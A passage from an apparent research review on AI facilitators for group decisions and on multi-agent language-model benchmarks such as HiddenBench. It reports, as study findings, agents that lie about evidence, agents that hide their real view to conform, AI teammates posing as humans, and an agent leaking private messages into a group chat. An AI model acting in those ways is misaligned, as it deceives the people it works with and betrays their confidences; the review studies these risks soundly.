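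The groups whose agent did not intervene made the most accurate decisions. Agents that asked questions brought out more unshared facts, but when they did not also organise those facts, members felt less in control, were less satisfied and made worse decisions. Hsu attributes this to the extra mental effort of handling the information. Agents that only organised information were more popular, but did not get members to share enough to improve their decisions. Doing both offset some of the negative effects of the questions.

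In both Hsu's experiment and that of Alsobay and colleagues, an AI drew out more facts without improving decisions. Hsu's results also suggest that a facilitator should help members handle new facts as it asks for them, but this is evidently not enough, because Alsobay and colleagues' facilitator was supposed to do both. Hsu's control groups did better, but this may not be entirely because they had no intervention, since Hsu lists the influence of members who started out with the correct preference as a limitation.

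### Facilitation without a correct answer

Other recent experiments use tasks with no objectively best option, so they cannot show whether an AI improves decisions. But they help show when an AI increases agreement and what else it may change.

*Real-Time Group Dynamics with LLM Facilitation* (Parisi, Thain and colleagues, 2026) describes experiments in which groups of three divided donations among charities. In the larger study, 225 groups each held three five-minute discussions: one with no facilitator, one with an AI that mainly summarised, and one with an AI that looked for problems such as premature agreement. Groups whose members agreed more closely had more influence over how the researchers donated real money.

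Neither facilitator significantly increased agreement. Most groups agreed almost completely by the end even without a facilitator, so there was little room for improvement, much as in Alsobay and colleagues' experiment. The large increase in agreement that Córdova and colleagues found with AI facilitation may therefore depend on a task that otherwise leaves many groups split.

The facilitators did affect where the money went. One charity, the Global Fund for Women, received 5.5 percentage points less with the problem-spotting AI than without a facilitator, and 3.8 points less with the summarising AI. The researchers suggest, based on the transcripts, that the AI often repeated the splits members proposed, which gave unusual proposals more prominence. They had not planned this analysis, so the result needs confirmation. If it is confirmed, a facilitator can influence a group's choice without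 inside knowledge and without recommending anything. In a hidden profile task, this influence could favour the best option or the decoy, depending on whose remarks the AI repeats.

Participants' impressions were also a poor guide to what the facilitators had done. They generally preferred discussions with an AI, often because they felt it had included everyone, but members took turns no more equally than they did without one. By contrast, Alsobay and colleagues found that more groups heard a new fact from every member. The two measures differ, though, because a person can add a fact without taking a larger share of the conversation.

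Much of the newest work aims to make facilitators pleasant and unobtrusive. In *Learning to GUIDE the Group*, Liu, Kuo and colleagues (2026) had language models write and repeatedly revise rules for facilitating, using recorded conversations with AI facilitators that followed the researchers' instructions. They then tested a facilitator following these rules on 154 new groups of three. It used 29% fewer words than the earlier facilitators, and participants reported feeling more comfortable speaking and less friction in the group.

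This suggests that an AI can interrupt less without making the experience worse, which would address a common complaint about GPT-4o in Alsobay and colleagues' experiment. But Liu and colleagues measured success by whether groups reached a deal in a negotiation, whether they agreed on a charity and how many messages they sent in an open discussion. A facilitator could do well on all these measures even if a group working on a hidden profile task unanimously chose the decoy.

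## What changes when the AI holds facts or speaks for members?

A facilitator with no facts of its own can work only with what members choose to say. An AI that has facts can supply what members leave out, and an AI that takes private messages can raise points they would rather not raise themselves. Either could bring more unshared facts into the discussion, but the group then has to decide how much to trust the AI.

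### An AI that knows the answer

In *How Can Teams Benefit From AI Team Members?*, Zercher, Jussupow and colleagues (2025) gave some teams a chatbot called Alex as an extra member. The 81 student teams did a version of the pilot-selection task that Schulz-Hardt and colleagues used in 2006. The best of the four candidates, here called Gamma, looks worse than every rival on each member's sheet. Participants spent ten minutes memorising their sheets and then talked face to face for up to 30 minutes, with a bonus for choosing correctly.

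Alex ran on GPT-3.5, an early OpenAI model, and teams consulted it by typing on a laptop. In one condition, Alex had all 40 facts. In another, it had one of the three sheets and took the place of the third person. The researchers told teams that Alex had relevant information, but not how much.

| Team | Teams choosing Gamma | Teams following Alex's advice | Trust in Alex (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
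| Three people, no AI | 7 of 25 (28.0%) | – | – |
| Three people, Alex with all the facts | 19 of 28 (67.9%) | 19 of 24 (79%) | 3.47 |
| Two people, Alex with one sheet | 8 of 28 (28.6%) | 9 of 22 (41%) | 3.21 |

The fully informed Alex recommended Gamma, the correct choice, so a team could succeed by typing one question and adopting the reply. The 67.9% therefore shows that most teams will act on the advice of a well-informed AI, but it does not show that members pooled what they knew.

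Some teams seem to have done more than copy the answer. Alex gave its complete list of facts to 22 of the 28 teams, and 18 of those chose Gamma, compared with only one of the other six. The list may have persuaded people where a bare recommendation would not have. But teams decided what to ask Alex, and those that wanted the full list may have been more willing to rely on Alex anyway. Comparing this Alex with one that listed every fact but recommended nobody would help separate the two explanations.

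The fully informed Alex made teams' success less dependent on their starting preferences. In the other two conditions, 14 of the 15 successful teams included someone who had favoured Gamma before the discussion. With the fully informed Alex, success had no clear relationship to having such a member. This could happen whether teams deferred to Alex or weighed the facts fairly.

Anyone who can give an AI all the members' facts could also give those facts to the members. In Schulz-Hardt and colleagues' version of the task, all 19 groups with full information chose the best candidate, a higher success rate than that of the teams with the fully informed Alex. An AI adviser of this kind makes most sense when there is too much information for people to read, and its main job is then to analyse that information rather than to mediate.

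### An AI that knows only its share

The partly informed Alex recommended a wrong candidate, as the researchers intended. It had instructions to weigh all attributes equally and to suggest someone. On a single sheet, Gamma's strengths and weaknesses cancel out, while each rival is two points ahead. Teams were right to reject this advice, but those that did still had to find Gamma among the remaining candidates. All eight teams that succeeded had a member who already favoured Gamma.

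Alex's facts were much more useful than its advice. Combining its sheet with one member's sheet gives Gamma five strengths and three weaknesses, and each rival four of each, so a member who remembered their own sheet perfectly needed only Alex's list to see that Gamma was ahead. Alex gave that list to 22 teams, but only five chose Gamma. Some of the other teams probably failed because members had forgotten what was on their own sheets, which they no longer had.

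Zercher and colleagues attribute much of the rest to mistrust. Nobody else on the team could confirm the facts that only Alex had, and in the videos, these facts seemed to surprise people more than unshared facts from a human colleague did. Members also questioned the partly informed Alex more than twice as often as the fully informed one. When Alex had all the facts, each fact was also on at least one member's sheet, so somebody could recognise it.

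This explanation is plausible, but the experiment can't isolate it. The two versions of Alex also differed in whether their advice was right and in how many people they worked with. The gap in trust was only about a quarter of a point, and bad advice alone might have caused it.

The nearly identical success rates of 28.6% and 28.0% don't show that a partly informed AI is useless either, because those teams had replaced a person with the AI. They lost someone who might have favoured Gamma and gained a member that could recite its whole sheet. With so few teams, the true difference could also be as large as 24 percentage points in either direction. A fairer test of adding an AI would keep the number of people the same in every condition. It could also let the AI say that it had only some of the facts and ask for the others before recommending anyone.

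An AI could even start with no facts and collect them all by questioning each member in private. It would then know as much as the first Alex, but a correct answer would be evidence of pooling because its knowledge would have come from the group. This would work only if members told the AI things they would not tell one another.

### Speaking through an AI

In *Can You Say This for Me?*, Shen, McMahan and colleagues (2026) built SecondVoice, a system for people who want to make a point without saying it themselves. Everyone in the room wears a headset that shows a virtual character, Bob, sitting at the table. A member privately chooses whether to question, challenge, agree or suggest, then picks a topic and one of three points that a language model has drafted. The system rewords the point to suit the conversation, and Bob says it at the next pause without naming the member.

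Sixteen students in four groups tried SecondVoice and an anonymous text board. They did two tasks, a hidden profile about choosing a university president and a ranking of items for survival at sea. Eight students reported using SecondVoice for something they did not say aloud, compared with three for the text board. This difference could be due to chance (p = .06).

In the three sessions with recorded use, Bob, a speaking character, delivered 13 points from five people. Related discussion followed four of those points within 20 seconds, but the researchers saw nothing comparable after the six posts on the text board. One student said text was easy to overlook, unlike a speaking character.

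This pilot can't show whether SecondVoice improves decisions. Each group used a different channel for each task, so only two groups used SecondVoice on the hidden profile. The two channels also differed in many ways besides the voice, including the effort needed to enter a point.

SecondVoice may also be poorly suited to unshared facts. It drafts its suggestions from the discussion so far, and members can't type their own. If nobody has mentioned a candidate's greatest strength, the three drafts are unlikely to include it. One student kept asking for new suggestions but got similar ones. SecondVoice seems better at conveying a doubt about what others have said than a fact only one person knows.

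### When the speaker has less power

Members who could suffer for disagreeing have the most reason to want a messenger. Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating LLM-Powered Dissenting Minority Support in Power-Imbalanced Group Decision-Making*, divided 96 people in South Korea into 24 chat groups, each with three "seniors" and one "junior". The junior believed that the seniors could award them a bonus.

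The researchers created disagreement by telling seniors to value safe choices and juniors to value bold ones. No option was correct, so this was not a hidden profile task. The results concern how people felt and behaved, not whether the AI helped them decide well.

Every group had one discussion without AI and one with it. In half the groups, GPT-4o posted its own gentle counterarguments to the majority view, usually as questions. In the other half, it did the same, but the junior could also send it private messages, which it reworded and posted as its own. Only the junior knew that it was relaying messages. The table gives the juniors' averages, with ratings out of 7. Psychological safety means feeling able to disagree without being punished.

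| | No AI | AI counterarguments | Counterarguments and relay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychological safety | 4.25 | 4.08 | 3.17 |
| Feeling marginalised | 3.46 | 2.92 | 4.42 |
| Satisfaction with the process | 3.79 | 4.92 | 2.92 |
| Characters typed | 578 | 535 | 709 |

The relay made juniors feel less safe, although it was meant to protect them. The evidence is weak for Lee and colleagues' claim that it increased participation. Juniors typed more characters but did not send more messages, and the increase in characters was not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

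Interviews suggest why the relay backfired. "It's an AI, so I just kind of ignored it," one senior said. Juniors weren't harmed when seniors ignored the AI's own counterargument, but when seniors ignored a relayed message, the junior watched the group dismiss their opinion and could not defend it as their own. Juniors also had to follow the discussion while writing to the AI, then wait for its next turn, which came only once every eight messages.

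Counterarguments from the AI alone were better received. One junior said they made disagreeing feel less lonely. But the counterarguments had little visible effect on the outcome, since about 80% of final decisions still matched the seniors' preferences. The size of all these effects is uncertain because each half of the experiment had only 12 juniors.

People do not always welcome an AI that disagrees. In *The Social Blindspot in Human–AI Collaboration*, Yan, Han and colleagues (2025) placed 905 people in teams of three without telling them that some teammates might be AI. Contrarian AI teammates lowered psychological safety and the quality of discussion. These agents posed as people and challenged their teammates throughout, whereas Lee and colleagues' AI was labelled as an AI and mostly asked questions. Either difference could explain why people responded worse to the contrarian agents.

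An older experiment, *The Eyes Have It* (McLeod, Baron and colleagues, 1997), did use a hidden profile and found a similar conflict. It compared groups making an investment decision face to face with groups using software, either anonymously or under their names. Members with a minority opinion argued for it most often when they were anonymous, but their arguments had the most influence, on both private opinions and group decisions, when they made them face to face. An AI that relays members' arguments could therefore bring more of them into the discussion but reduce their influence on the decision.

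### Consent and confidentiality

A member who tells an AI something in private needs to know what it will do with the information. The member might allow the AI to reword a point and post it once, but not to use it whenever it seems relevant. The AI can give a secret away even by asking a question. For example, if a member privately reports a problem with a candidate's references and the AI then asks whether anyone has checked them, the group may guess why it asked.

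Other people besides the member who sends a message have an interest in it. *It's My Agent, Not Me* (2025) asks people to judge messages from an AI assistant as the sender, as the recipient and as the person the information is about. In a hiring discussion, that last person is the candidate, who usually hasn't agreed to have an AI share the information.

*The Tool-to-Entity Threshold* (2026) describes an AI agent, Liv, that took part in a group chat and also exchanged private messages with the person who built it. Information could leak between the private messages and the group chat, and members who had agreed to have an AI in the chat had not necessarily understood this risk.

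Telling everyone how a relay works can remove the anonymity it offers. In Lee and colleagues' groups, a relayed message against the seniors' favourite could have come only from the junior. The junior stayed anonymous because the seniors did not know the relay existed. In a real workplace, members would normally learn what the software can do, so the seniors could suspect the junior of writing every objection, including those the AI came up with itself.

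### Guessing who said it

In a small group, removing the name from a comment leaves few possible authors. In a group of three, a member who did not write the comment has a 50% chance of guessing who did, and in a group of five the chance is still 25%.

People who know one another do better than chance at guessing who wrote an anonymous comment. Hayne, Pollard and Rice (2003), in *Identification of Comment Authorship in Anonymous Group Support Systems*, tested 32 groups of three to five business students who had been together for about four months. After an anonymous typed discussion, the students tried to match comments to authors and could leave blanks when unsure. They got 60% of their guesses right, compared with 35% expected by chance. The figure falls to 43% if blanks count as misses. Humorous comments were the easiest to attribute.

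An AI that rewords messages can remove jokes and habits of style, but the content can still reveal who supplied it. If only one member has interviewed the candidate's former employer, a fact from that interview identifies the source however the AI phrases it. To solve a hidden profile, a group most needs the facts that only one member holds, and these are the hardest to deliver anonymously. Announcing who knows what helped groups solve murder mysteries, but it also makes the source of each fact easier to identify.

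SecondVoice gave a more reassuring result. In 14 interviews, the researchers asked whether students had worked out who was behind Bob's remarks. Only one student reported doing so, for a single remark, by noticing who was silent when Bob spoke. But nobody had asked the students to guess during the discussion, and they had little reason to care.

### Errors in rewording

Rewording can change how much a fact counts. "Missed one training deadline" is a minor weakness, while "has trouble meeting deadlines" could end a candidacy. With SecondVoice, members approved a point before the system produced the final wording. In one case, Bob turned a student's point into a longer claim, which the student marked as only partly correct.

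If the AI distorts an unshared fact, only the member who supplied it can notice and object, and that member is trying to stay anonymous. SecondVoice let authors send a clarification through Bob, but it had no way to publicly withdraw a statement.

Letting members edit and approve the exact words would reduce this risk, and Lee and colleagues recommend it. But it would take time, and students using SecondVoice already complained that Bob sometimes spoke after the group had moved on. In a hidden profile task, a mediator could quote the fact word for word and change only the sentence around it.

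### Facts that nobody vouches for

Members already give less credit to a fact that only one person knows. When the fact is relayed anonymously, as in anonymous group support software, they also can't question the person who knows it. If an AI relays it, they may also mistake a fact that someone remembered for one the AI made up. Lee and Lee (2026), in *Rethinking AI-Mediated Minority Support in Power-Imbalanced Group Decision-Making*, argue that relayed dissent loses influence both because the system hides its author and because the majority then discounts it as the work of a machine.

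Anonymity can also give a point too much weight. If one member sends the same objection three times, the group may think three people share it. A rival could also plant a false claim without having to answer for it. A mediator could merge repeated points from the same person, but it would need another source to detect a false claim.

Labelling a message as coming from an unnamed member might restore some of its credibility. It would also reveal that someone disagrees, which Lee and colleagues designed their relay to conceal. A supporting document could let the group check the fact without questioning its source, as long as more than one person had access to the document.

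Where the risk of speaking is modest, the mediator could instead help members speak for themselves. It could privately tell a member that their fact seems new and important, then ask the group for objections to give them a natural moment to mention it. Similarly, one student who used SecondVoice let Bob introduce a point and joined the discussion once others had taken it up. Members who speak up give up some anonymity but can answer questions, correct mistakes and take credit for the idea.

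## How do groups made up only of language models perform?

Experiments with people are slow. Alsobay and colleagues needed about 1,400 participants to compare four conditions once. If language models could play the group members, a developer could try hundreds of versions of a mediator in a day. These tests would be informative only if groups of models fail at hidden profile tasks for much the same reasons as groups of people do.

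### How HiddenBench works

The best-known test of groups made up only of language models is HiddenBench, a set of 65 tasks presented in *Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs* (Li, Naito and Shirado, ICML 2026). Each group member, called an agent, is a copy of a language model with its own set of facts.

In one task, four agents play village leaders who must choose where to evacuate. Everyone knows that West City has well-stocked hotels, that East Town offers shelter and that a mudslide has blocked the walking trails to North Hill. One agent also knows that the river is just below the bridge to West City, and another that a dam upstream is about to release water. These two facts rule out West City only when combined. The other two agents hold a similar pair of facts about the tunnel to East Town. That leaves North Hill, which villagers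 can still reach by road.

Li and colleagues wrote three of the tasks by hand and adapted five from experiments with people. For the rest, they had GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model from 2025, write 200 candidates. The instructions asked for one unshared fact per agent, a decoy that looked best to every agent, and an answer that the group could establish only by combining all the unshared facts. GPT-4.1 agents then attempted each candidate without discussion, in ten sessions with all the facts and ten with the facts divided. The researchers kept the 57 candidates for which at least 80% of agents chose correctly with all the facts and at most 20% did so with the facts divided.

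### The gap between groups and single agents

Li and colleagues tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google, Alibaba and Meta. The agents voted, discussed the problem and voted again, without knowing that their facts differed. After discussion, 30.1% of votes were correct, compared with 80.7% for single agents that had all the facts. These figures count individual agents rather than groups, so a group in which half the agents vote correctly counts as half a success.

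Google's Gemini-2.5-Pro did best, scoring 67.1% after discussion and about 98% when given all the facts. GPT-5-Nano, a small OpenAI model, gained nothing from discussion. Skill at solving the tasks alone did not reliably predict success in a group. GPT-5 set to minimal reasoning had the widest gap between the two scores, at 75 percentage points.

### Where the groups fail

To find out whether agents were failing to share facts or failing to use them, Li and colleagues changed the discussion in several ways on 18 of the tasks. In one condition, the software added everything an agent knew to its first message. In another, an extra agent summarised the facts mentioned so far after each round.

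A third condition divided the discussion into two stages. For two rounds, each agent shared one or two relevant facts and gave one reason why the leading option might be wrong. Each agent then summarised the strongest evidence and the remaining uncertainty before voting. Nobody told the agents that they had different information.

| Condition | GPT-4.1 | Gemini-2.5-Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary discussion | 3.7% | 17.3% |
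| Summarising agent | 24.1% | 71.3% |
| Exchange facts, then decide | 80.0% | 72.7% |
| Forced disclosure | 92.6% | 98.2% |

Forced disclosure almost eliminated the failure, so the agents could use the facts once they had them. The summaries helped GPT-4.1 much less, presumably because a summary can't include a fact that nobody has mentioned. Gemini's agents must either have already been mentioning more of the decisive facts or have started to after seeing the summaries.

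These gains are large partly because the starting point was unusually low. Across all 65 tasks, GPT-4.1 reached about 34% with ordinary discussion and Gemini-2.5-Flash reached 55%. The 18 tasks may have been harder than average, or the discussions may have run differently. The two-stage discussion would still be a large improvement over 34%.

Another reason GPT-4.1 succeeded after forced disclosure is that the researchers had discarded the generated tasks it often failed when given all the facts.

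Instructions alone helped less. On the three handwritten tasks, 23.3% of GPT-4.1 agents chose correctly after an ordinary discussion. Telling them that they might have different information raised this to 36.7%, and telling them to share everything raised it to 46.7%, well short of the 73.3% who chose correctly when they had all the facts. The basic instructions included a request to keep each message to one or two sentences, so an agent that had seven shared facts and one unshared fact, and couldn't tell which was which, could easily leave out the unshared one.

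Longer discussions did not clearly help. Accuracy rose from 10.8% after five rounds to 23.3% after 15, then fell to 13.3% after 20. Li and colleagues suggest that long discussions entrench a wrong consensus, but the experiment used only three tasks, so the fall could be due to chance.

### Larger groups and dissenters

Larger groups generally did worse. GPT-4.1 agents were right 51.4% of the time in groups of three, 32.1% in groups of four and 2.3% in groups of seven, although groups of six did better than groups of five. Groups of different sizes were given different tasks, and there were only five tasks for each size above four.

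Some decline is built into the design, because each extra agent holds another fact that the group needs. If each agent independently reveals its fact with probability q, the chance that all n facts are revealed is qⁿ. With q = 0.8, that chance falls from 51% for three agents to 21% for seven. GPT-4.1's performance fell more steeply, so the larger groups probably had other problems too. Unlike these agents, a new colleague in a workplace may bring facts that others already have.

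Li and colleagues also told some agents to argue against the others. In groups of four GPT-4.1 agents, one dissenter raised accuracy from 23.3% to 49.2%, but further dissenters brought smaller gains. One dissenter raised GPT-5-mini's accuracy from zero to 27.8% but cut Gemini-2.5-Flash's from 88.9% to 30.6%. These results come from only three tasks, but the differences are large. A developer's decision to use a dissenter would probably depend on which model they tested.

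### Newer models do better

The 15 models that Li and colleagues tested date from 2025 or earlier. *BASIS* (Ruan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports more recent results on all 65 tasks, with eight rounds of ordinary discussion. Alibaba's Qwen3.8-27B scored 67.4% and DeepSeek-V4-Flash scored 71.5%. Both match or beat the best of the earlier 15, although they are open-weight models and neither is its developer's strongest.

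A longer instruction raised these scores to 75.3% and 79.2%. It asked agents to consider what the others might know or lack, and to use this to ask a targeted question, share missing evidence or revise their choice. This addresses the weakness that Li and colleagues identified in their agents, which rarely acted as if others might know something different.

Scores vary greatly with how researchers run the discussion. In *Consilience* (Babu, Kaur and colleagues, 2026), the same DeepSeek model solved only 38.4% of the tasks when agents simply took turns, compared with 90.7% when it had all the facts. The tasks are public, so newer models may have seen them during training.

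In August and September 2026, Mansuri, Wang and colleagues ran nine models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash, for *Multi-Agent Discussion Gains Less When Dissent Is Withheld* (2026). Discussion produced large gains on HiddenBench. But the setup removed much of the task's original difficulty, because the instructions told every agent that each participant held a private piece of information, and agents could choose one of their facts to show the group in each round.

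The 30.1% average therefore no longer describes what models can do. Current models can pool facts fairly well, especially with a hint that others know different things, but in an ordinary discussion they still often do worse than they could with all the facts.

### Asking the right agent for the right thing

Babu and colleagues built a controller that works much like a facilitator who has no inside knowledge. After each message, every agent reports a probability for each option. The controller uses these probabilities and the transcript to estimate how divided the group is, whether the last message added anything new, and whether the group is becoming confident without good evidence.

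It then chooses one of four moves: challenge the leading answer, ask an agent to explain a disagreement, request a new fact, or bring in an agent that has said little. Challenges go to the agent whose view differs most from the group's, and requests for facts go to the agent that has spoken least.

Across 12 models, groups with a controller that followed fixed rules solved an average of 83% of tasks, compared with 26% for groups that took turns. Agents that had all the facts but no discussion averaged 70%. The agents in groups with a controller may have used the facts better because they received a few relevant ones at a time instead of one long list.

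When the controller's first choice looks poor, the full system also tests possible moves on copies of the discussion. This can't be done with people, but the gains did not depend on it, as the fixed rules averaged 84% across 15 models without this step. Accuracy fell most when Babu and colleagues removed the move that brings in quiet agents. Requests for new facts were also important, while challenges to the leading answer mattered less. For groups of models, at least, a mediator seems to help more by asking quiet members for facts than by challenging the leading answer.

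The information a mediator asks for also matters. Chu and Shen (2026), in *What Must LLM Agents Communicate?*, give the example of two agents checking whether a customer received the right connector. One knows which of two types the customer ordered, and the other knows which type arrived. If both types are equally likely, each agent correctly estimates a 50% chance of a match, whichever type it has been told. The agents learn nothing by exchanging these estimates, but they can work out whether the connector is right by exchanging the types.

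In a test built on this idea, combining the agents' probability estimates gave 44 correct answers out of 60, while passing on the underlying facts gave 60. A mediator that collects only members' preferences and confidence can lose the information needed to solve a hidden profile task, even if every member reports honestly.

Chu and Shen also tested whether agents do better when one asks for what it needs before the other shares information. One agent held a table of up to 64 entries and another knew which entry they needed. With a tight limit on message length, agents got all 100 answers right when the second agent asked first, compared with 74 when the first agent sent as much of the table as would fit. Asking first gave no advantage when a compact code let the whole table fit in one message. The tasks were artificial and the models fairly small, but a specific question also helps people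 choose what to say when they can't say everything.

*When Do Institutions Beat Intelligence?* (Han, 2026) compares the effect of better communication with that of a more capable model. Agents received some of 16 clue cards that together identified one of 12 possible answers. Software checked each agent's report against its card and put the valid reports into a shared table. With this help, a model with 8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that make up a model) beat an unaided 70-billion-parameter model by 58 percentage points, using the same number of model calls.

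Accuracy depended on how many of the decisive clues the agents shared. It was 26% when they shared an average of 36% of the clues, 96% when they shared 76%, and 100% when they shared all of them. Han does not conclude that smaller models are better in general. Their advantage disappears if the software can't check the reports, or if a stronger model can assemble the evidence by itself. The software also had access to the original cards and a guarantee that the agents together saw all of them, whereas a mediator in a meeting usually has neither.

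### When agents hide disagreement or lie

Agents may know that the majority is wrong and still go along with it. Mansuri and colleagues model this with three rates:

- c is how often an agent that disagrees with the visible majority publicly gives the majority's answer.
- a is how often an agent that goes along in this way also adopts that answer in private.
- γ is the net rate at which agents that see disagreement move from a wrong answer to the right one.

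When almost everyone is wrong, each round multiplies the number of correct agents by about 1 − ca + (1 − c)γ. The second term is the loss from conformity, and the third is the gain from open disagreement. The correct minority grows only if the gain exceeds the loss, which means that c must be below

c* = γ / (γ + a).

If a is 0.5 and γ is 0.6, the threshold is about 55%. A correct minority that hides its view 40% of the time grows by 16% a round, while one that hides it 70% of the time shrinks by 17%.

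In experiments, discussion generally helped less the further a group's withholding rate exceeded its threshold, and telling agents to answer honestly made it help more. But when the researchers made four models' public answers match their private ones, only GPT-4o-mini improved. The other three, including GPT-5.6 Luna and Gemini 3.8 Flash, had withheld almost nothing.

The formula also leaves out the central problem of a strong hidden profile, where no member is right at the start and somebody has to supply a new fact. Mansuri and colleagues found that the formula underestimated how often groups recovered from a wrong majority, because it cannot represent a member sharing a private clue.

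Models that reasoned before answering tended to share facts that supported their own choice and leave out those that pointed to the correct one, which resembles a finding from research on people. The older GPT-4o-mini brought out more of the decisive evidence but used it less well. On the researchers' own hidden profile task, turning reasoning off, or down as far as possible, increased the gain from discussion in all six models they tried. A stronger model may therefore need more help from a mediator with sharing facts, even if it needs less help with using the facts others share.

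False facts do more damage than missing ones. In *When Truth Is Distributed*, Yan, Yue and colleagues (2026) gave five agents partial views of an object's movements and asked where it ended up. They ran 120 stories with each of GPT-5.5, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Grok-4.5. When all agents were honest, at least three of the four agents other than the key witness found the right place 72.5% of the time. When the key witness lied about what it had seen, this fell to 14.2%. In about half of the failures, the agents agreed on the false location, and in the rest they did not agree.

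Honest agents kept spreading the false story even after the liar had left. When observers with no evidence of their own were added, groups agreed on the wrong place less often, but they were not helped to find the right one. A mediator without facts might likewise slow a group down without being able to supply what the liar concealed.

A prominent speaker can also mislead a group by being confident. In *Social Networks of LLM Agents*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) adapted HiddenBench for groups of 24 agents and planted a confidently wrong leader. When agents listened mainly to the most influential speakers, they followed the leader. Spreading their attention more widely raised accuracy by 64 percentage points. The agents used an older, fairly weak model, but the result is a reason to test whether a mediator's summaries favour whoever already dominates the discussion.

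### Half of the human problem

Groups of language models tested on HiddenBench mostly failed because the decisive facts did not come out, and they did well once those facts came out. Faulmüller and colleagues found that people, by contrast, often choose the decoy even with all the facts available.

Part of this contrast may come from the tasks, since HiddenBench's facts mostly rule options out, like clues in a murder mystery, and are harder to discount than a weakness in a job candidate. The procedure may also contribute, because HiddenBench's prompt for the final vote includes the discussion but doesn't remind the agent of its first vote, so agents may have had no earlier choice to defend. For people, making that first choice seems to cause much of the trouble. A fairer comparison would give models and people the same candidate-selection task and remind the models of their first choice.

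Until someone closes that gap, developers who tune a mediator on groups of models risk solving only the first half of the problem. As an invented example, suppose the facts mentioned favour the best option in half of all groups, only those groups can succeed, and conversion is 95% for models and 35% for people. Mediator A draws out more facts, so the evidence favours the best option in 80% of groups. Mediator B draws out no new facts but helps members follow the evidence, which raises conversion to 100% for models and 70% for people. The solution rates would then be as follows.

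| | Groups of models | Groups of people |
|---|---|---|
| No mediator | 48% | 18% |
| Mediator A | 76% | 28% |
| Mediator B | 50% | 35% |

Someone who tested both mediators on groups of models would pick A and probably discard B, even though B is the better mediator for people. This could happen even if the test accurately measured how the mediators perform with models.

### Can simulated groups screen mediators?

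Developers can already use simulated groups to find faults that need fixing before a mediator is used with people. They can check whether the mediator interrupts too often, invents facts, reveals a private message, or repeats one member's points more than another's. They can also simulate rare situations, such as a member who lies, without putting anyone through them.

Tests on model-only groups can also help developers choose which ways of asking for facts to try first, though with less certainty. HiddenBench agents left facts out largely because they did not consider that others might lack them. People also forget, worry about how they look, or have reasons to keep quiet, so a question that works on a cooperative model may not work on a nervous junior employee.

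The evidence does not yet support using simulated groups to decide which mediator improves human decisions most. The only direct comparison of people and language models in HiddenBench covers three tasks, on which 38.5% of people and 23.3% of GPT-4.1 agents chose correctly after discussion. Even identical averages would not justify relying on simulated groups, because one kind of group might fail to mention the relevant facts while the other mentioned them but then ignored them.

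Validation should start by giving simulated groups the same tasks, facts and discussion time as human groups. The simulated groups should match human groups on conversion and on their coverage of shared and unshared facts. They should also respond to changes as people do. For example, they should perform better when members genuinely disagree before discussion and worse when they have to choose early.

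Published experiments are a weak test of whether groups of models behave like human groups, because the models' training data may include the results. Developers could also produce human-looking failures by telling agents to be stubborn or forgetful, but those failures would only reflect the developers' assumptions. New tasks and unpublished human results would provide a stronger test.

Researchers could get the most direct evidence by running several mediators on simulated groups, publishing their predictions, and then testing all of the mediators on people. If they tested only the winners, they wouldn't find out whether any mediator that did badly in simulation is useful to people. Four mediators can finish in 24 orders, so a random guess has about a 4% chance of matching the human results, provided the human trials are large enough to tell the mediators apart.

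Alsobay and colleagues' task would be a good first check of a simulation, because a faithful one should show the AI facilitator bringing out more facts without improving the final choice.

Developers would need to repeat the validation as models change. A dissenter's effect depends on which model plays the members, and newer models pool facts much better than those of 2025. As models improve at the task, groups of them may become less like the human groups they are supposed to represent.

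## Which measures separate real help from more talk?

An evaluator can measure an AI mediator's effect at several points between a group's first message and its final choice. The easiest measures to collect come early, and a group can do better on all of them and still choose the decoy. Later measures are more informative about the decision, but each can mislead in a different way.

### Messages, speaking balance and satisfaction

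The simplest measure is how much members talk, in messages or words. Evaluators often add a measure of how evenly they talk, such as the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when everyone contributes equally and rises towards 1 as one person takes over. For n members who contribute x₁ to xₙ words, with an average of m, it is

G = (sum of |xᵢ − xⱼ| over all ordered pairs of members) / (2n²m).

Suppose three people write 100, 60 and 40 words. The differences between their word counts are 40, 60 and 20, which add up to 240 when each pair is counted twice. Dividing by 2 × 9 × 66.7 gives 0.20. The highest possible value is (n − 1)/n, or 0.67 for three people and 0.80 for five, so scores from groups of different sizes are not directly comparable.

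Message counts and Gini coefficients can miss a real change. In Córdova and colleagues' study, groups sent about 26 messages on average, with a Gini coefficient of about 0.19, and neither figure differed significantly between conditions. Yet the share of groups that unanimously chose the best candidate rose from 33% to 57% with AI.

A discussion can also get longer without members saying any more. In the larger of the two experiments by Parisi and colleagues, discussions averaged 134 words without a facilitator and 315 with the summarising AI. Members wrote 128 of those 315 words, slightly fewer than without a facilitator, and the AI wrote the rest.

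The results also depend on whether discussion is measured per person or per team. Zercher and colleagues counted how often teams mentioned or repeated facts, then divided by the number of people. On this measure, teams with the partly informed AI (0.78) discussed about twice as much as teams without AI (0.38) and 50% more than teams with the fully informed AI (0.52). But the teams with the partly informed AI had two people, while the others had three. Multiplying by the number of people gives a total of 1.56 for both kinds of AI team and 1.14 for teams without AI.

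There is some evidence that the kind of talk matters as well as the amount. *Information Sharing and Team Performance* (Mesmer-Magnus and DeChurch, 2009) pooled 72 studies covering 4,795 groups. In 51 of the studies, researchers measured what the paper calls uniqueness, or how much members discussed information that not everyone had. In the other 21, they measured openness, or how freely members communicated in general. In one of these, researchers asked members whether their team kept them "in the loop".

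Both kinds of sharing were linked to better performance, but one link was stronger than the other. Mesmer-Magnus and DeChurch had expected uniqueness to be the better predictor because it adds to the information a team can use, while openness helps mainly by building trust and making new facts more likely to come up. Later pooled results suggest that this holds for face-to-face teams, but that openness matters more in virtual teams. Open talk may therefore be worth encouraging in a text chat, though a team can't solve a hidden profile unless that talk brings out unshared facts.

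Medical Xpress (2009) covered the 2009 analysis with the claim that "talkier" teams are less effective. That claim goes well beyond the paper's abstract, which links more information sharing to better performance in every type of study compared. An evaluator should not count extra talk as either help or harm.

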